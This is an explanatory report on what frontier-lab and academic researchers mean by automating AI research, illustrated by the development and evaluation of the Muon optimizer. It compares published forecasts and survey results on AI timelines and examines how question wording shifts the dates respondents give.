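# What frontier-lab and academic researchers mean by automating AI research

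## What are the two kinds of AI research, and what could automating them mean?

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable or cheaper to run. Much of it happens at frontier labs and in academia. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the best available. Academic machine-learning researchers mostly work in universities, have far less computing power, and mainly produce peer-reviewed papers. People in both settings now use AI for part of their work and have tried to forecast when it will do the rest. People at the labs tend to name earlier dates, perhaps because the two groups disagree about AI, or perhaps because they have different work in mind.

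### From an idea to a released model

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, used to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Training repeatedly feeds the model text, measures the error in its predictions and adjusts the weights slightly. The rule for adjusting them is called the optimizer. For years the standard optimizer was AdamW, which calculates a separate adjustment for every weight.

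Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) proposed a different rule in *Muon*. Most weights in a language model sit in matrices, and Muon adjusts each matrix as a whole. It keeps a running sum $M$ of recent error signals, which factors as $M = U\Sigma V^{\top}$, where $\Sigma$ holds the strength of the push in each direction. Muon drops $\Sigma$ and applies roughly $UV^{\top}$, so every direction gets a push of the same size and a few strong ones cannot dominate. Coming up with a method like this is ideation, which means proposing research questions, hypotheses and methods rather than carrying them out. Jordan and colleagues then ran a small experiment, comparing Muon with AdamW and two other optimizers on a model of 124 million parameters. They reported that Muon improved sample efficiency (the model learns as much from less text) by more than 30% and added less than 3% to the running time.

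Many methods look good on small models but disappoint on big ones, and nobody can afford to try them all on a big model. Choosing among them takes research taste, the skill of judging which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and which results to trust. Moonshot AI, a Chinese lab that publishes more about its methods than the leading American labs, chose Muon.

In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) found that Muon's gain shrank as they moved to bigger models and more text. The weights kept growing, past the range that the number format could represent precisely. The team fixed this by adding weight decay, which AdamW already included and which shrinks every weight a little at each step. On a model with 800 million parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, Muon with weight decay beat both plain Muon and AdamW. The team then fitted a scaling law, a formula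 that predicts how a model's error falls as compute, data or model size grows. (Compute is the computing power available for training models and running experiments.) By their fit, Muon needed about 52% of the compute that AdamW needed for the same result.

Much of the work in this step was research engineering, which means writing, running, debugging and speeding up the code and infrastructure that experiments and training runs need. A large model is spread over many chips. With AdamW, each chip can update its own slice of the weights independently, but Muon needs the whole matrix. So Moonshot's engineers wrote a version in which each chip gathers the slices, computes the full update and keeps only the part it needs.

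Before the full training run, Moonshot tried a mid-sized model with 53 billion parameters and hit a new problem. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports that the scores in the model's attention mechanism, which determine how much each token draws on every other, quickly passed 1,000. Scores that high usually bring sudden jumps in error and sometimes ruin a run. The team's fix, QK-Clip, checks the largest score $S$ in each part of the mechanism. If $S$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, QK-Clip shrinks the weights behind that score by a combined factor of $\tau/S$. With $\tau$ set at 100, the team trained Kimi K2, a model with 1.04 trillion parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens without any of these jumps.

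The earlier steps were cautious because the last one took so much compute. A common rule of thumb is that training compute is proportional to the number of tokens multiplied by the number of parameters used for each token. K2 uses 32 billion parameters per token, so by this rule the full run took roughly 6,000 times the compute of the 800-million-parameter test.

After training K2 further in tool use and other skills, the team tested it on public benchmarks and published its weights. K2 solved 65.8% of the software problems in one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. Moonshot had also changed the data and the architecture, so the scores cannot show how much Muon contributed. A second trillion-parameter run with AdamW for comparison would have cost about as much as the first. Another Chinese lab, DeepSeek-AI, evidently found the case for Muon good enough. Its *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model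 of 1.6 trillion parameters trained with Muon on 33 trillion tokens. The report has about one page on the optimizer and about nine on infrastructure.

### From a question to a published paper

Four researchers at Stanford University studied the same kind of improvement, but they investigated whether speedups that others had claimed were real. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) listed ten new optimizers, including Muon, whose inventors had claimed speedups of 1.4 to 3 times over AdamW. Yet hardly any lab had adopted one to train its models, with Kimi K2 the notable exception.

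They suspected that earlier comparisons had tested carefully tuned new optimizers against a badly tuned AdamW, and only on small models. That suspicion is also an example of research taste, in this case about which results to trust. It held up well. In a widely copied training recipe for a 100-million-parameter model, changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast, which is about the speedup researchers had claimed for many of the new optimizers.

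The experiments covered eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on models from 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Training data ranged from one to eight times the "Chinchilla" ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which earlier work had found to use compute most efficiently. For each optimizer on the smaller models, the team changed one setting at a time until no further change helped. They then worked out how the best values of the sensitive settings change with scale and extrapolated to the largest model. With this tuning, no optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the advantage fell to about 1.1 times.

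That fits poorly with Moonshot's estimate that Muon nearly halves the compute needed for training. Part of the difference may come from the set-up, since Wen and colleagues point out that Moonshot tested only the basic Chinchilla ratio. But the Stanford hardware was equivalent to about 12 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and by the same rule of thumb K2's run took some 2,000 times the compute of the Stanford team's largest test. Neither result establishes how much Muon saves on a trillion-parameter model. Hardware also shaped the academic findings in another way. A concurrent study by Semenov and colleagues ranked Muon lower, and the Stanford team attributed most of the discrepancy to batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each adjustment. Semenov and colleagues appear to have worked mainly with one to eight chips, where small batches make sense.

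The write-up set out the claims, the comparisons with rival studies and the best settings for each optimizer, and the team released its code and the records of its runs. The last step was peer review, in which other researchers assess a paper before a conference accepts it. Wen and colleagues presented theirs as a poster at ICLR 2026, one of the field's main conferences. The project gave the field a better-founded belief about optimizers and a warning about how to test them, but it didn't produce a new model.

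### Four things "automating AI research" can mean

Researchers define "automating AI research" broadly. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, includes any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI R&D, up to AI systems driving the entire process. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes a range from using AI to suggest hypotheses to deploying teams of artificial researchers that do everything. Four points along that range are worth naming separately, and the Muon story can be retold for each.

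| Meaning | How the Muon improvement would have gone | What people would still do |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance: AI helps with tasks | A researcher thinks of Muon and runs the tests, while a model drafts code and helps with the algebra | Nearly everything |
| Delegation: AI does most tasks under human direction | Researchers pick Muon and ask for a larger test; agents write the multi-chip code, run it and report that the weights are growing | Choose the question, interpret the results, approve each next step |
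| Autonomous projects: AI runs whole projects | Someone asks for cheaper training; AI systems propose Muon, diagnose its failures, devise QK-Clip and write it all up | Set the goal and the budget, decide whether to use the result |
| Full automation: AI builds its successor without people | AI systems decide that optimizers deserve attention, then design, train and evaluate the next model, which carries on from there | None of the research |

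AI assistance in research is now ordinary. *When and How Does Muon Precondition?*, a theoretical paper from October 2026, includes a statement on how its authors used AI. They used generative tools to help with the proofs, experiment code, figures and translation, and developed the research questions, conceptual framework and theorem statements themselves. This division matches the distinction between execution and ideation almost exactly.

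Researchers already delegate some kinds of work to AI. One lab employee told the July 2025 workshop that he had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built alone. Coding agents do this kind of work. They are AI systems that write, run and correct code over many steps with little human direction.

Autonomous projects exist so far in simplified settings, and one of them involves Muon. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran agents on a public contest that Jordan started, in which entrants train a 124-million-parameter model to a target error in as few steps as possible. Muon is the optimizer to beat. Anthropic's Opus repeatedly stopped work, while OpenAI's Codex kept going but could spend hours on variations of the same few settings. The organisers had already done much of a researcher's work by fixing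 the model, the data and the architecture, and choosing the measure of success.

Full automation has not happened. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes it as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor" and says the company is not there yet. In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) puts the chance of AI R&D with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more, a view he says he holds reluctantly. He describes a system powerful enough that it "could plausibly" build its own successor, and a lab might have such a system and still keep people in charge of it.

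People can therefore agree on the facts and still give different dates for when AI will automate the kind of work that produced Muon. Someone who takes "automate" to mean assistance could truthfully say it already has, while someone who means full automation and shares Clark's odds would say it will probably happen by the end of 2028, more than three years after the workshop found AI assistance widespread in the labs.

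Toner and colleagues arrange the four parts of AI R&D as a ladder, with software and hardware engineering at the bottom, followed by conducting experiments, ideation, and strategy and leadership at the top. Two years earlier, the researchers Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* had a similar view, and thought engineering would be easier to automate than generating ideas. AI may still be able to do some of the higher-level work. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. But this is a much narrower task than deciding what a lab should work on next year.

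One could score each task separately instead of using the single word "automation". Epoch AI, a research group, has tried this with more than sixty tasks from a frontier company's research workflow, rating each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The scores are hard to combine. If AI made 80% of a project instantaneous and left the other 20% as slow as before, the whole project would be only five times faster. This is known as Amdahl's law, and it is one reason a lab could delegate most of its tasks to AI and still be far from full automation.

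### Different work, or different views of AI?

When lab researchers hear "automating AI research", they may picture Moonshot's path, a long series of coding jobs and test runs, most of which end in a number that is better or worse than the last one. Academics may picture the Stanford project, where the hard part was suspecting that a whole literature had used a weak baseline and then convincing other researchers of it. If so, the two groups could agree about what AI can do and still give different dates for when AI research will be automated. Alternatively, both may picture much the same work but disagree about how fast AI is improving or what will hold it back.

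The workshop gives some support to each. Its participants came from frontier companies, universities, government and civil society. Those with strong views fell into two clusters, one expecting rapid progress to very high automation and the other a slower climb with an early plateau. Toner and colleagues found that the two clusters easily talked past each other because they had different mental models of how automation would proceed. But those models were mostly about bottlenecks, such as whether people would keep discovering new kinds of work that AI could not yet do, so the disagreement doesn't show that lab staff and academics have different jobs in mind.

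The lab and academic groups also overlap. Muon began outside Moonshot, as public code. Liu and colleagues included a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the Stanford team then tested the method that Moonshot had scaled up. Lab staff publish papers, and academics consult for labs or leave to join them. A survey that divides respondents into "lab" and "academic" is sorting them by current employer, and some will have done both kinds of work.

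## What dates have the two groups given?

People at frontier labs usually predict that AI research will be automated in 2028 or close to it. Outside experts' median date for AI matching people at nearly all work is around 2050. The lab dates come mainly from executives speaking in public, but also from an open statement from July 2026 with 1,224 signatures and a survey of Anthropic's staff. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares the staff survey with a survey of US adults. Two well-known outside figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of experts and a survey of conference authors. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives new results from the panel, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the survey.

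| Who | When | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | October 2025 | An "intern-level" AI research assistant | "Plausible" by September 2026; OpenAI says it met this goal |
| Sam Altman | October 2025 | A "legitimate AI researcher" | "Plausible" by March 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind | 2025 | An automated AI researcher | "A few years away" |
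| Jack Clark, co-founder of Anthropic | May 2026 | An AI model fully trains its successor | 60% or more by the end of 2028 |
| 1,224 employees of frontier companies | July 2026 | Automation of AI research | No date; the companies believe they "could be close" |
| 1,334 Anthropic staff | August 2026 | AI is able to make a Nobel-level discovery | 91% expect it by 2030 |
| US adults | August 2026 | AI is able to make a Nobel-level discovery | 39% expect it by 2030 |
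| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century | Median 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same as for the experts | Median 2047 |
| 2,778 conference authors | October 2023 | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2047 |

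Most of the dates in these rows are for different events. Only the lab leaders and the employees' statement refer to AI research itself, while the experts and conference authors gave dates for AI that can do nearly everything. The Nobel question is the only one that both lab staff and outsiders answered, and those outsiders were the American public, not academics. So the 22 years between 2028 and 2050 don't measure how far apart the two groups are.

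### What lab leaders have predicted

Altman announced OpenAI's two targets in a livestream in October 2025. Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) quotes him as saying "we think it is plausible" that the company would reach them on time, and that the targets were the "core thrust" of its research programme. "Plausible" could mean a 30% chance or an 80% chance. Other people tend to drop this hedge when they repeat the date. Chan and colleagues write that Altman "expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028". A target also differs from a forecast, because OpenAI is spending money to hit it and may have picked an ambitious date to push its staff.

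The nearer target date has already arrived. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had a research intern "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is delegation, as in the Muon example. People at OpenAI still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or deploy a system.

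Whether OpenAI met the target depends on how often an intern has to succeed, and the definition doesn't give a rate. In November, OpenAI released more data in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They had a 79% success rate at checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a model after training. These numbers don't contradict the September claim, since a system can finish some tasks that take days and still fail at many that take an afternoon. But a lab would probably check most of the work of a human intern with this record. It seems fair to say that OpenAI met the target by its own definition, and that the definition is fairly modest.

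The later target, March 2028, is more ambitious but also keeps people involved. OpenAI describes its automated researcher as working "under human supervision" to make progress on deep learning and alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it doesn't know how to safely achieve full recursive self-improvement, a process in which AI helps develop better AI, which then contributes to further advances. So OpenAI could meet its 2028 target with its whole research staff still at work.

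Clark is forecasting a much bigger event, though his date is only nine months later. In his essay, the event was AI R&D with no human involvement. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described it as a model "fully training its successor". In an interview for that article, Clark said it was more likely than not that by the end of 2028 someone could tell an AI system to "make a better version of yourself" and it would do so completely autonomously.

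An AI system could meet one of these wordings without meeting the other. If it used Moonshot's published recipe to train a new model from start to finish, fixing every crash on the way, it would arguably have fully trained its successor, even though people invented Muon and QK-Clip. To meet the interview wording, the system would have to find the improvements itself. Clark seems to mean this harder version, because he told Axios that people outside the technology have always had to supply the ideas, and that a technology able to generate ideas for improving itself would be new.

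Hassabis said in 2025 that an automated AI researcher was "a few years away", a remark that Chan and colleagues cite. He gave no probability or specific year, so his statement is compatible with Altman's target, Clark's forecast, and 2030.

Axios called Clark's announcement partly "a positioning play", since Anthropic has built its brand on being the responsible lab, but also pointed to some evidence that the company means it. Anthropic's new research institute, which Clark heads, asks in its agenda how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems suddenly start improving extremely fast. Axios wrote that labs don't plan drills for problems they think are decades away. This suggests that Anthropic's leaders take an early date seriously enough to prepare for it, although a company might reasonably prepare for something it considers only 10% likely.

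### What lab employees expect

In *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, the employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately control the pace of automated AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), counted 1,224 signatures on 29 July and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the text. A few days later, the software developer Simon Willison quoted a total of 1,324.

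The signatories committed themselves to less than news coverage suggested. The coverage made it look as if more than a thousand insiders were predicting that their own jobs would soon be automated. Part of the relevant sentence reads that the leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". It attributes the belief to the companies, so someone who thinks they are too optimistic could still sign in good conscience. It also gives no date and doesn't define "automating". A person might well sign because a 10% chance of very rapid progress seems worth preparing for.

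The statement is also a petition, so there is no count of the people who read it and declined to sign. Staff who think automation is decades away had little reason to sign. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The signatories included 533 people who worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta, so about three-quarters came from two companies. Although the statement is good evidence that the idea of automating AI research soon is respectable among lab leaders, it is poor evidence of what a typical lab researcher expects, or when.

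The Anthropic survey is better for that. Park (2026) describes its method in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the report. Anthropic polled its staff from 9 to 12 August 2026, and 1,334 people from all departments answered. Later that month, the polling company Morning Consult put mostly the same questions to 10,980 US adults, asking half about 2027 and half about 2030. In one group of questions, respondents said when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, whether or not anyone would use it that way. The tasks ranged from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery.

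The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now but disagreed about what it will be able to do by 2030. The gap on the Nobel question was 91% to 39%, though a Nobel-level discovery is an odd proxy for automated AI research. An AI system could make one brilliant discovery in chemistry and still be unable to run a training project for a month, and a lab could automate most of its routine experiments without any of them deserving a prize.

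Sacher and colleagues' question about people's own jobs comes closer, because an Anthropic researcher who answers it is in effect forecasting the automation of AI research. On average, Anthropic staff expected that by 2030 AI would be able to do the work that takes up 75% of their working time, compared with 28% among employed US adults. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. However, the headline figures for staff combine researchers with everyone else at the company.

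They also fall well short of full automation. By Amdahl's law, handing 75% of the work to AI would make a person at most four times as fast. If most Anthropic staff shared Clark's view that AI R&D will probably need no people by the end of 2028, one might expect a higher average for 2030. But the average includes many people whose jobs have nothing to do with research, and the question was about their *current* work, which may differ from their work in 2030. Still, it is weak evidence that a typical employee expects slower or less complete automation than Clark does. A breakdown by department would help settle this.

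Differences in method probably explain little of the gap between Anthropic's staff and the public. The adults came from an online panel that people choose to join, and Morning Consult weighted their answers to match the US population, while Anthropic didn't weight its staff's answers. The analysis also left out adults who answered "don't know", who made up between 12% and 21% depending on the question. Including them would lower the 39% on the Nobel question to between 31% and 34%, which would widen the gap. In September, about a month later, Morning Consult asked another 7,613 adults the same questions, and the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen to 44%, which is still less than half the staff figure.

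In both groups surveyed, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues infer that staff and the public share a view of how the labour market works but start from different beliefs about what AI will be able to do, perhaps because their experience of it differs. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said it cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic staff.

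This is relevant to the argument between labs and academia because forecasts differed widely even though everyone answered the same question, so different definitions can't explain the whole gap. But academics who study machine learning know far more about AI than the average American, and many use the same tools as lab staff, so the gap between them and the labs could be much smaller.

### What outside experts expect

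The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, asked its panel when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster, meaning someone with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments, said 2047. Both dates assume that this happens this century, so they are earlier than they would be if they included scenarios in which it takes longer or never happens.

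This event is much broader than automating AI research. AI research is a mainly non-physical occupation, so anyone who expects AI to beat top professionals in all such occupations by 2050 should expect it to beat top AI researchers by then, and possibly decades earlier. Someone might think that coding and running experiments will be easy to automate because a computer can check the results, but that AI will struggle for a long time with negotiation or psychotherapy. That person could consistently answer 2030 for AI research and 2050 for the institute's question.

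The panel's median is harder to reconcile with the strong form of Clark's forecast. Both can be right only if AI builds better versions of itself, without help, for about twenty years before it can beat the best lawyers and accountants. That could happen if each version were only slightly better than the last, or if a shortage of compute slowed the process. But Clark and many others who expect AI to build its own successors also think that this may make progress much faster. At least some of the difference between 2028 and 2050 therefore probably reflects a real disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

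Grace and colleagues asked about a still broader milestone, machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their respondents gave it a 50% chance by 2047. They answered in October 2023, before coding agents were in wide use, and many may have changed their minds since, so the figure is a weak guide to what conference authors think at the end of 2026. The question's wording also made a large difference to the dates respondents gave.

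### Who counts as an academic?

Grace and colleagues chose people who had published at leading AI venues. Many of them work for companies, although such people are commonly described as academics. A Google DeepMind researcher who published a conference paper in the right year could qualify, and so could a student who moved to OpenAI a month later. The headline date therefore pools people in universities with people in industry, and it may understate the difference between labs and academia because some lab researchers are counted in both groups.

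The institute's panel includes computer scientists, people who work in the AI industry, economists and policy specialists, so their forecasts can be compared. In its first results, published in late 2025, the institute reported no systematic differences between these groups' beliefs. This is evidence against a large gap between industry and academia. However, "industry" covers far more companies than the few that train frontier models, and many computer scientists don't do machine-learning research. The early results suggest that working for a company isn't enough to make people predict very early dates, but they don't show whether working at a frontier lab is.

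The "lab" side has a similar problem because Clark and all the surveyed staff work for Anthropic, and most of the statement's first-day signatories worked there or at OpenAI. There is less evidence about Google DeepMind and none about Chinese labs such as Moonshot and DeepSeek. Claims about what "the labs" expect are therefore often based only on what Anthropic and OpenAI have chosen to publish.

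The comparison is also between prominent individuals and the typical member of a large group. Altman, Hassabis and Clark run or helped to found companies whose value depends partly on AI improving quickly, and investors, recruits and governments listen to what they say in public. They also see unreleased models and internal results that outsiders don't. For *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) interviewed 25 researchers at labs and universities. The reasons they mentioned for the split included inside experience, hype, and the tendency of people who believe in the technology to join the labs.

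A survey median has different weaknesses. Respondents have little at stake, may spend only a minute on a question, and rarely have to defend their answer. The median also doesn't show how much they disagree. Half of the institute's experts gave a date of 2050 or earlier, and some of them may well agree with Clark. A fairer comparison would ask everyone the same question, then compare lab leaders with prominent professors and the median lab researcher with the median academic researcher.

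## How much does the wording of a question move the date?

Asking everyone the same question would make the comparison fairer, but the dates would still depend on which question was asked. In an October 2023 survey, AI researchers were randomly assigned one of two questions about when machines will outperform people at everything. The combined forecast was 2047 from the group asked about every task and 2116 from the group asked about every occupation.

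Both dates come from the survey of conference authors, whose final version Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025. The researchers assigned respondents to the two groups at random, so most of the 69 years between the dates must come from the questions. This framing effect, a change in answers caused by how a question is worded, is larger than the whole gap between the labs' dates and the outside experts' dates.

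### How the survey worked

The research group AI Impacts set out to survey everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. It found 18,459 working email addresses and offered $50 for about 16 minutes' work. Of those contacted, 2,778 people (15%) answered. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, argues that this is a normal rate for a large survey of specialists, and points out that a similar survey of AI researchers got 4%. The invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to avoid attracting people because of their strong views about AI risk.

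The team also looked up samples of people who had and hadn't answered the survey. People in industry were only 61% as common among those who had answered as among those who hadn't, so the survey leans further towards academics than the conferences do.

Each respondent gave three points on a curve, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The team fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's points. If $F_i(t)$ is the probability that person $i$ gives to the event happening within $t$ years, the combined forecast for $n$ people is the plain average:

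$$\bar F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$$

The headline date is the year in which $\bar F$ reaches 50%, which isn't necessarily the date that the middle respondent would give.

This kind of average can give odd results when people fall into camps. Suppose that 51 people out of 100 are certain of 2030 and the other 49 are certain of 2200. The average passes 50% in 2030, but if two of the 51 switch, it doesn't pass 50% until 2200. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found a similar split in answers to the occupation question. For 2080 and 2100, one big cluster of respondents gave probabilities near zero and another gave probabilities near 100%. So 2116 is partly a compromise between two camps, and perhaps few people hold that view.

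### Every task or every occupation?

The task question was about when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", which the team calls high-level machine intelligence. The occupation question was about "full automation of labor", when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions, the team told respondents to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt.

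An occupation is a bundle of tasks, or perhaps one large and complicated task. Either way, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so the date for tasks should be the same or later. Instead it was 69 years earlier. The averaging method isn't to blame, because the gap is also there in the raw answers that Adamczewski compiled. These are the medians:

| What respondents gave | Every task | Every occupation |
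|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they and others have suggested several explanations, some of which can be tested with the survey's data.

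Only the task question asked people to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". That difference seems unlikely to explain the gap between the answers. To lower a 50% chance within 40 years to a 10% chance within 50, people given the occupation question would have had to see roughly an 80% chance of a war or other disaster that stopped AI for decades. The same group also estimated when machines could do four specific jobs, again without being told to rule out disasters. Among those who gave probabilities, the median respondent saw a 90% chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2073, which is hard to reconcile with expecting AI progress to stop.

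Another suggestion, from the 2024 preprint by Grace and colleagues, is that people think of occupations as including physical work and tasks as purely mental. The respondents' answers count against this. Those given the occupation question also named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated, and the most common category was "Computer and Mathematical", with 91 answers, followed by science, healthcare, management and the arts. If physical work were the main obstacle, the building trades should be near the top. Respondents also expected AI to be able to install the wiring in a new house by about 2040, before they expected it to do every task.

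Respondents may also have ignored the instruction about feasibility and estimated when employers would actually replace their staff, since "full automation of labor" sounds like a description of an economy. The LessWrong post *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, by a former AI Impacts employee, points out that this would imply employers hiring people for more than fifty years to do jobs that machines could do better and more cheaply. Some jobs might well survive that way, but it's a strange thing to expect of most of the economy, and the survey can't show how many respondents had it in mind.

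The best guess in the same post is that the gap has something to do with what people imagine a "task" to be. One possibility is that they take the word to mean only well-specified work. A job also includes vague responsibilities that nobody would write down as a task, such as noticing that a project is going wrong. On this reading, a machine could do every task on any list and still be unable to do the whole job.

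The earlier questions may have encouraged this reading. According to the post, people dated four tasks from a list of 39 before they got the task question, and respondents expected all but six of the 39 to be feasible within ten years. People who got the occupation question had just dated four jobs and then thought of one that would be among the last to be automated. After that, nobody could sensibly give an early date for every occupation. The post suggests checking whether people who happened to see harder tasks gave later dates for "every task". If they did, the examples were influencing what "every task" meant to them.

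The most plausible explanation seems to be that respondents had a narrow idea of a task, which easy examples reinforced, though this is an inference from the pattern of answers. If so, 2047 and 2116 are partly dates for different events, and framing alone doesn't explain the whole 69-year gap. Anyone comparing published forecasts still faces much the same problem, because both questions sound like "when will machines be able to do everything?"

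### When could AI do a researcher's job?

The survey also had questions about AI research itself, both as tasks and as an occupation. The dates below are forecasts from October 2023. AI has since reached some of these milestones much sooner than forecast, so the dates are useful mainly for the gaps between them.

| Event | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Fine-tune an open-source language model so that it does better on a benchmark | 2028 or earlier |
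| Replicate a published machine-learning study | 2035 |
| Take a research question, run the study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference | 2042 |
| Do every task | 2047 |
| Solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2050 |
| Do the job of an AI researcher | Between 2050 and 2116 |
| Do every occupation | 2116 |

Respondents gave "AI researcher" a later date than all 39 tasks and the other three occupations, which were truck driver, retail salesperson and surgeon. These AI researchers thought AI would be able to write a conference paper by 2042, but that their own job would take at least eight years longer and possibly several decades. They skipped the "AI researcher" question more often than any other, though 90% of those who saw it answered.

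Some of that gap is consistent, because the paper task leaves out choosing the research question. Someone supplies the question in a sentence, and the AI system does the rest. In the Stanford study of optimizers, the crucial step was suspecting that earlier comparisons had used a badly tuned AdamW, and that came before there was a question to supply. An AI system could pass the paper test without being able to choose good research problems, but it could hardly do the whole job without that ability.

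The standards also differed. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for it in under a year, and the paper only had to be good enough for a leading conference to accept. For the occupation to count as automated, machines had to be both better and cheaper than human researchers. An AI system that wrote acceptable papers at ten times the cost of a PhD student would meet the first standard but not the second.

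A job also can't be fully automated until every part of it can be. Suppose that being a researcher takes ten separate skills, and that AI has a 50% chance of acquiring each one by 2035. If the chances are independent, the probability that AI has all ten is $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.1%. For the whole job to have a 50% chance, each skill would need a chance of about 93%. One advance would probably help with many skills at once, so the effect is smaller than this. But it always pushes the date for the whole job later, so a person who thinks clearly about probability should often give a later date for a job than for any of its parts.

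None of this explains why the date for "AI researcher" can be later than the date for "every task". "Every task" already includes the slowest part of the researcher's job, and both questions use the same standard of better and cheaper. The most likely explanation is again the narrow reading of "task".

Jobs can also change as machines take over parts of them. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares two occupations in which computers took over routine tasks. One became more specialised and better paid. The other was inventory clerks, whose wages fell by 13% but whose employment grew by 175%. Employers still needed people in both. Similarly, an AI researcher who imagines coding agents doing all of today's programming might expect to spend the time on other work, and so give a late date for the automation of the job.

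More recent forecasts show a similar contrast. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, twenty years before the same panel's date for AI beating top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The two events are different, so the gap isn't a framing effect, but a headline could describe either date as when experts expect AI to be "doing people's work".

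### A probability by a year, or a year for a probability?

Both questions also came in two formats. Half of the respondents gave the probability that machines could do every task within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half gave the number of years until they thought that probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. A person with consistent beliefs would give answers that fit the same probability curve in either format.

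For every task, the fixed-years group reached a 50% chance after 34 years (2057) and the fixed-probabilities group after 17 (2040). The headline date of 2047 comes from weighting the two formats equally. Grace and colleagues found that the fixed-years format gave later dates in every wave of the survey, but they don't know which format is more accurate.

The format also affects answers to narrower questions about single jobs and tasks. For the retail salesperson's job, the fixed-years group's median answer was a 50% chance by 2043. According to Adamczewski's analysis, about 85% of the fixed-probabilities group gave 2043 or an earlier year for the same 50% chance. Grace (2017) reported that in the 2016 wave, the median respondent thought either 16 or 28 of 32 tasks were more likely than not within ten years, depending on the format. She concluded that the researchers' guesses were "not super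 reliable" but better than nothing.

One possible reason is that the years in the question act as a hint. Someone who sees 10, 20 and 40 years may assume 40 is the far end of the reasonable range and leave some probability for later years. Without that hint, someone who has to name a year may think of the next couple of decades because they are easier to picture.

The format also affects how reliable the 2116 date is. The fixed-years group gave probabilities for the automation of every occupation only up to 50 years out, where their median was 10%. Later probabilities come from the shape of the fitted curve, which has to reach 100% eventually. Someone who thinks full automation will never happen can only give low probabilities, which the curve turns into a distant date.

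### How the answers changed between 2016 and 2023

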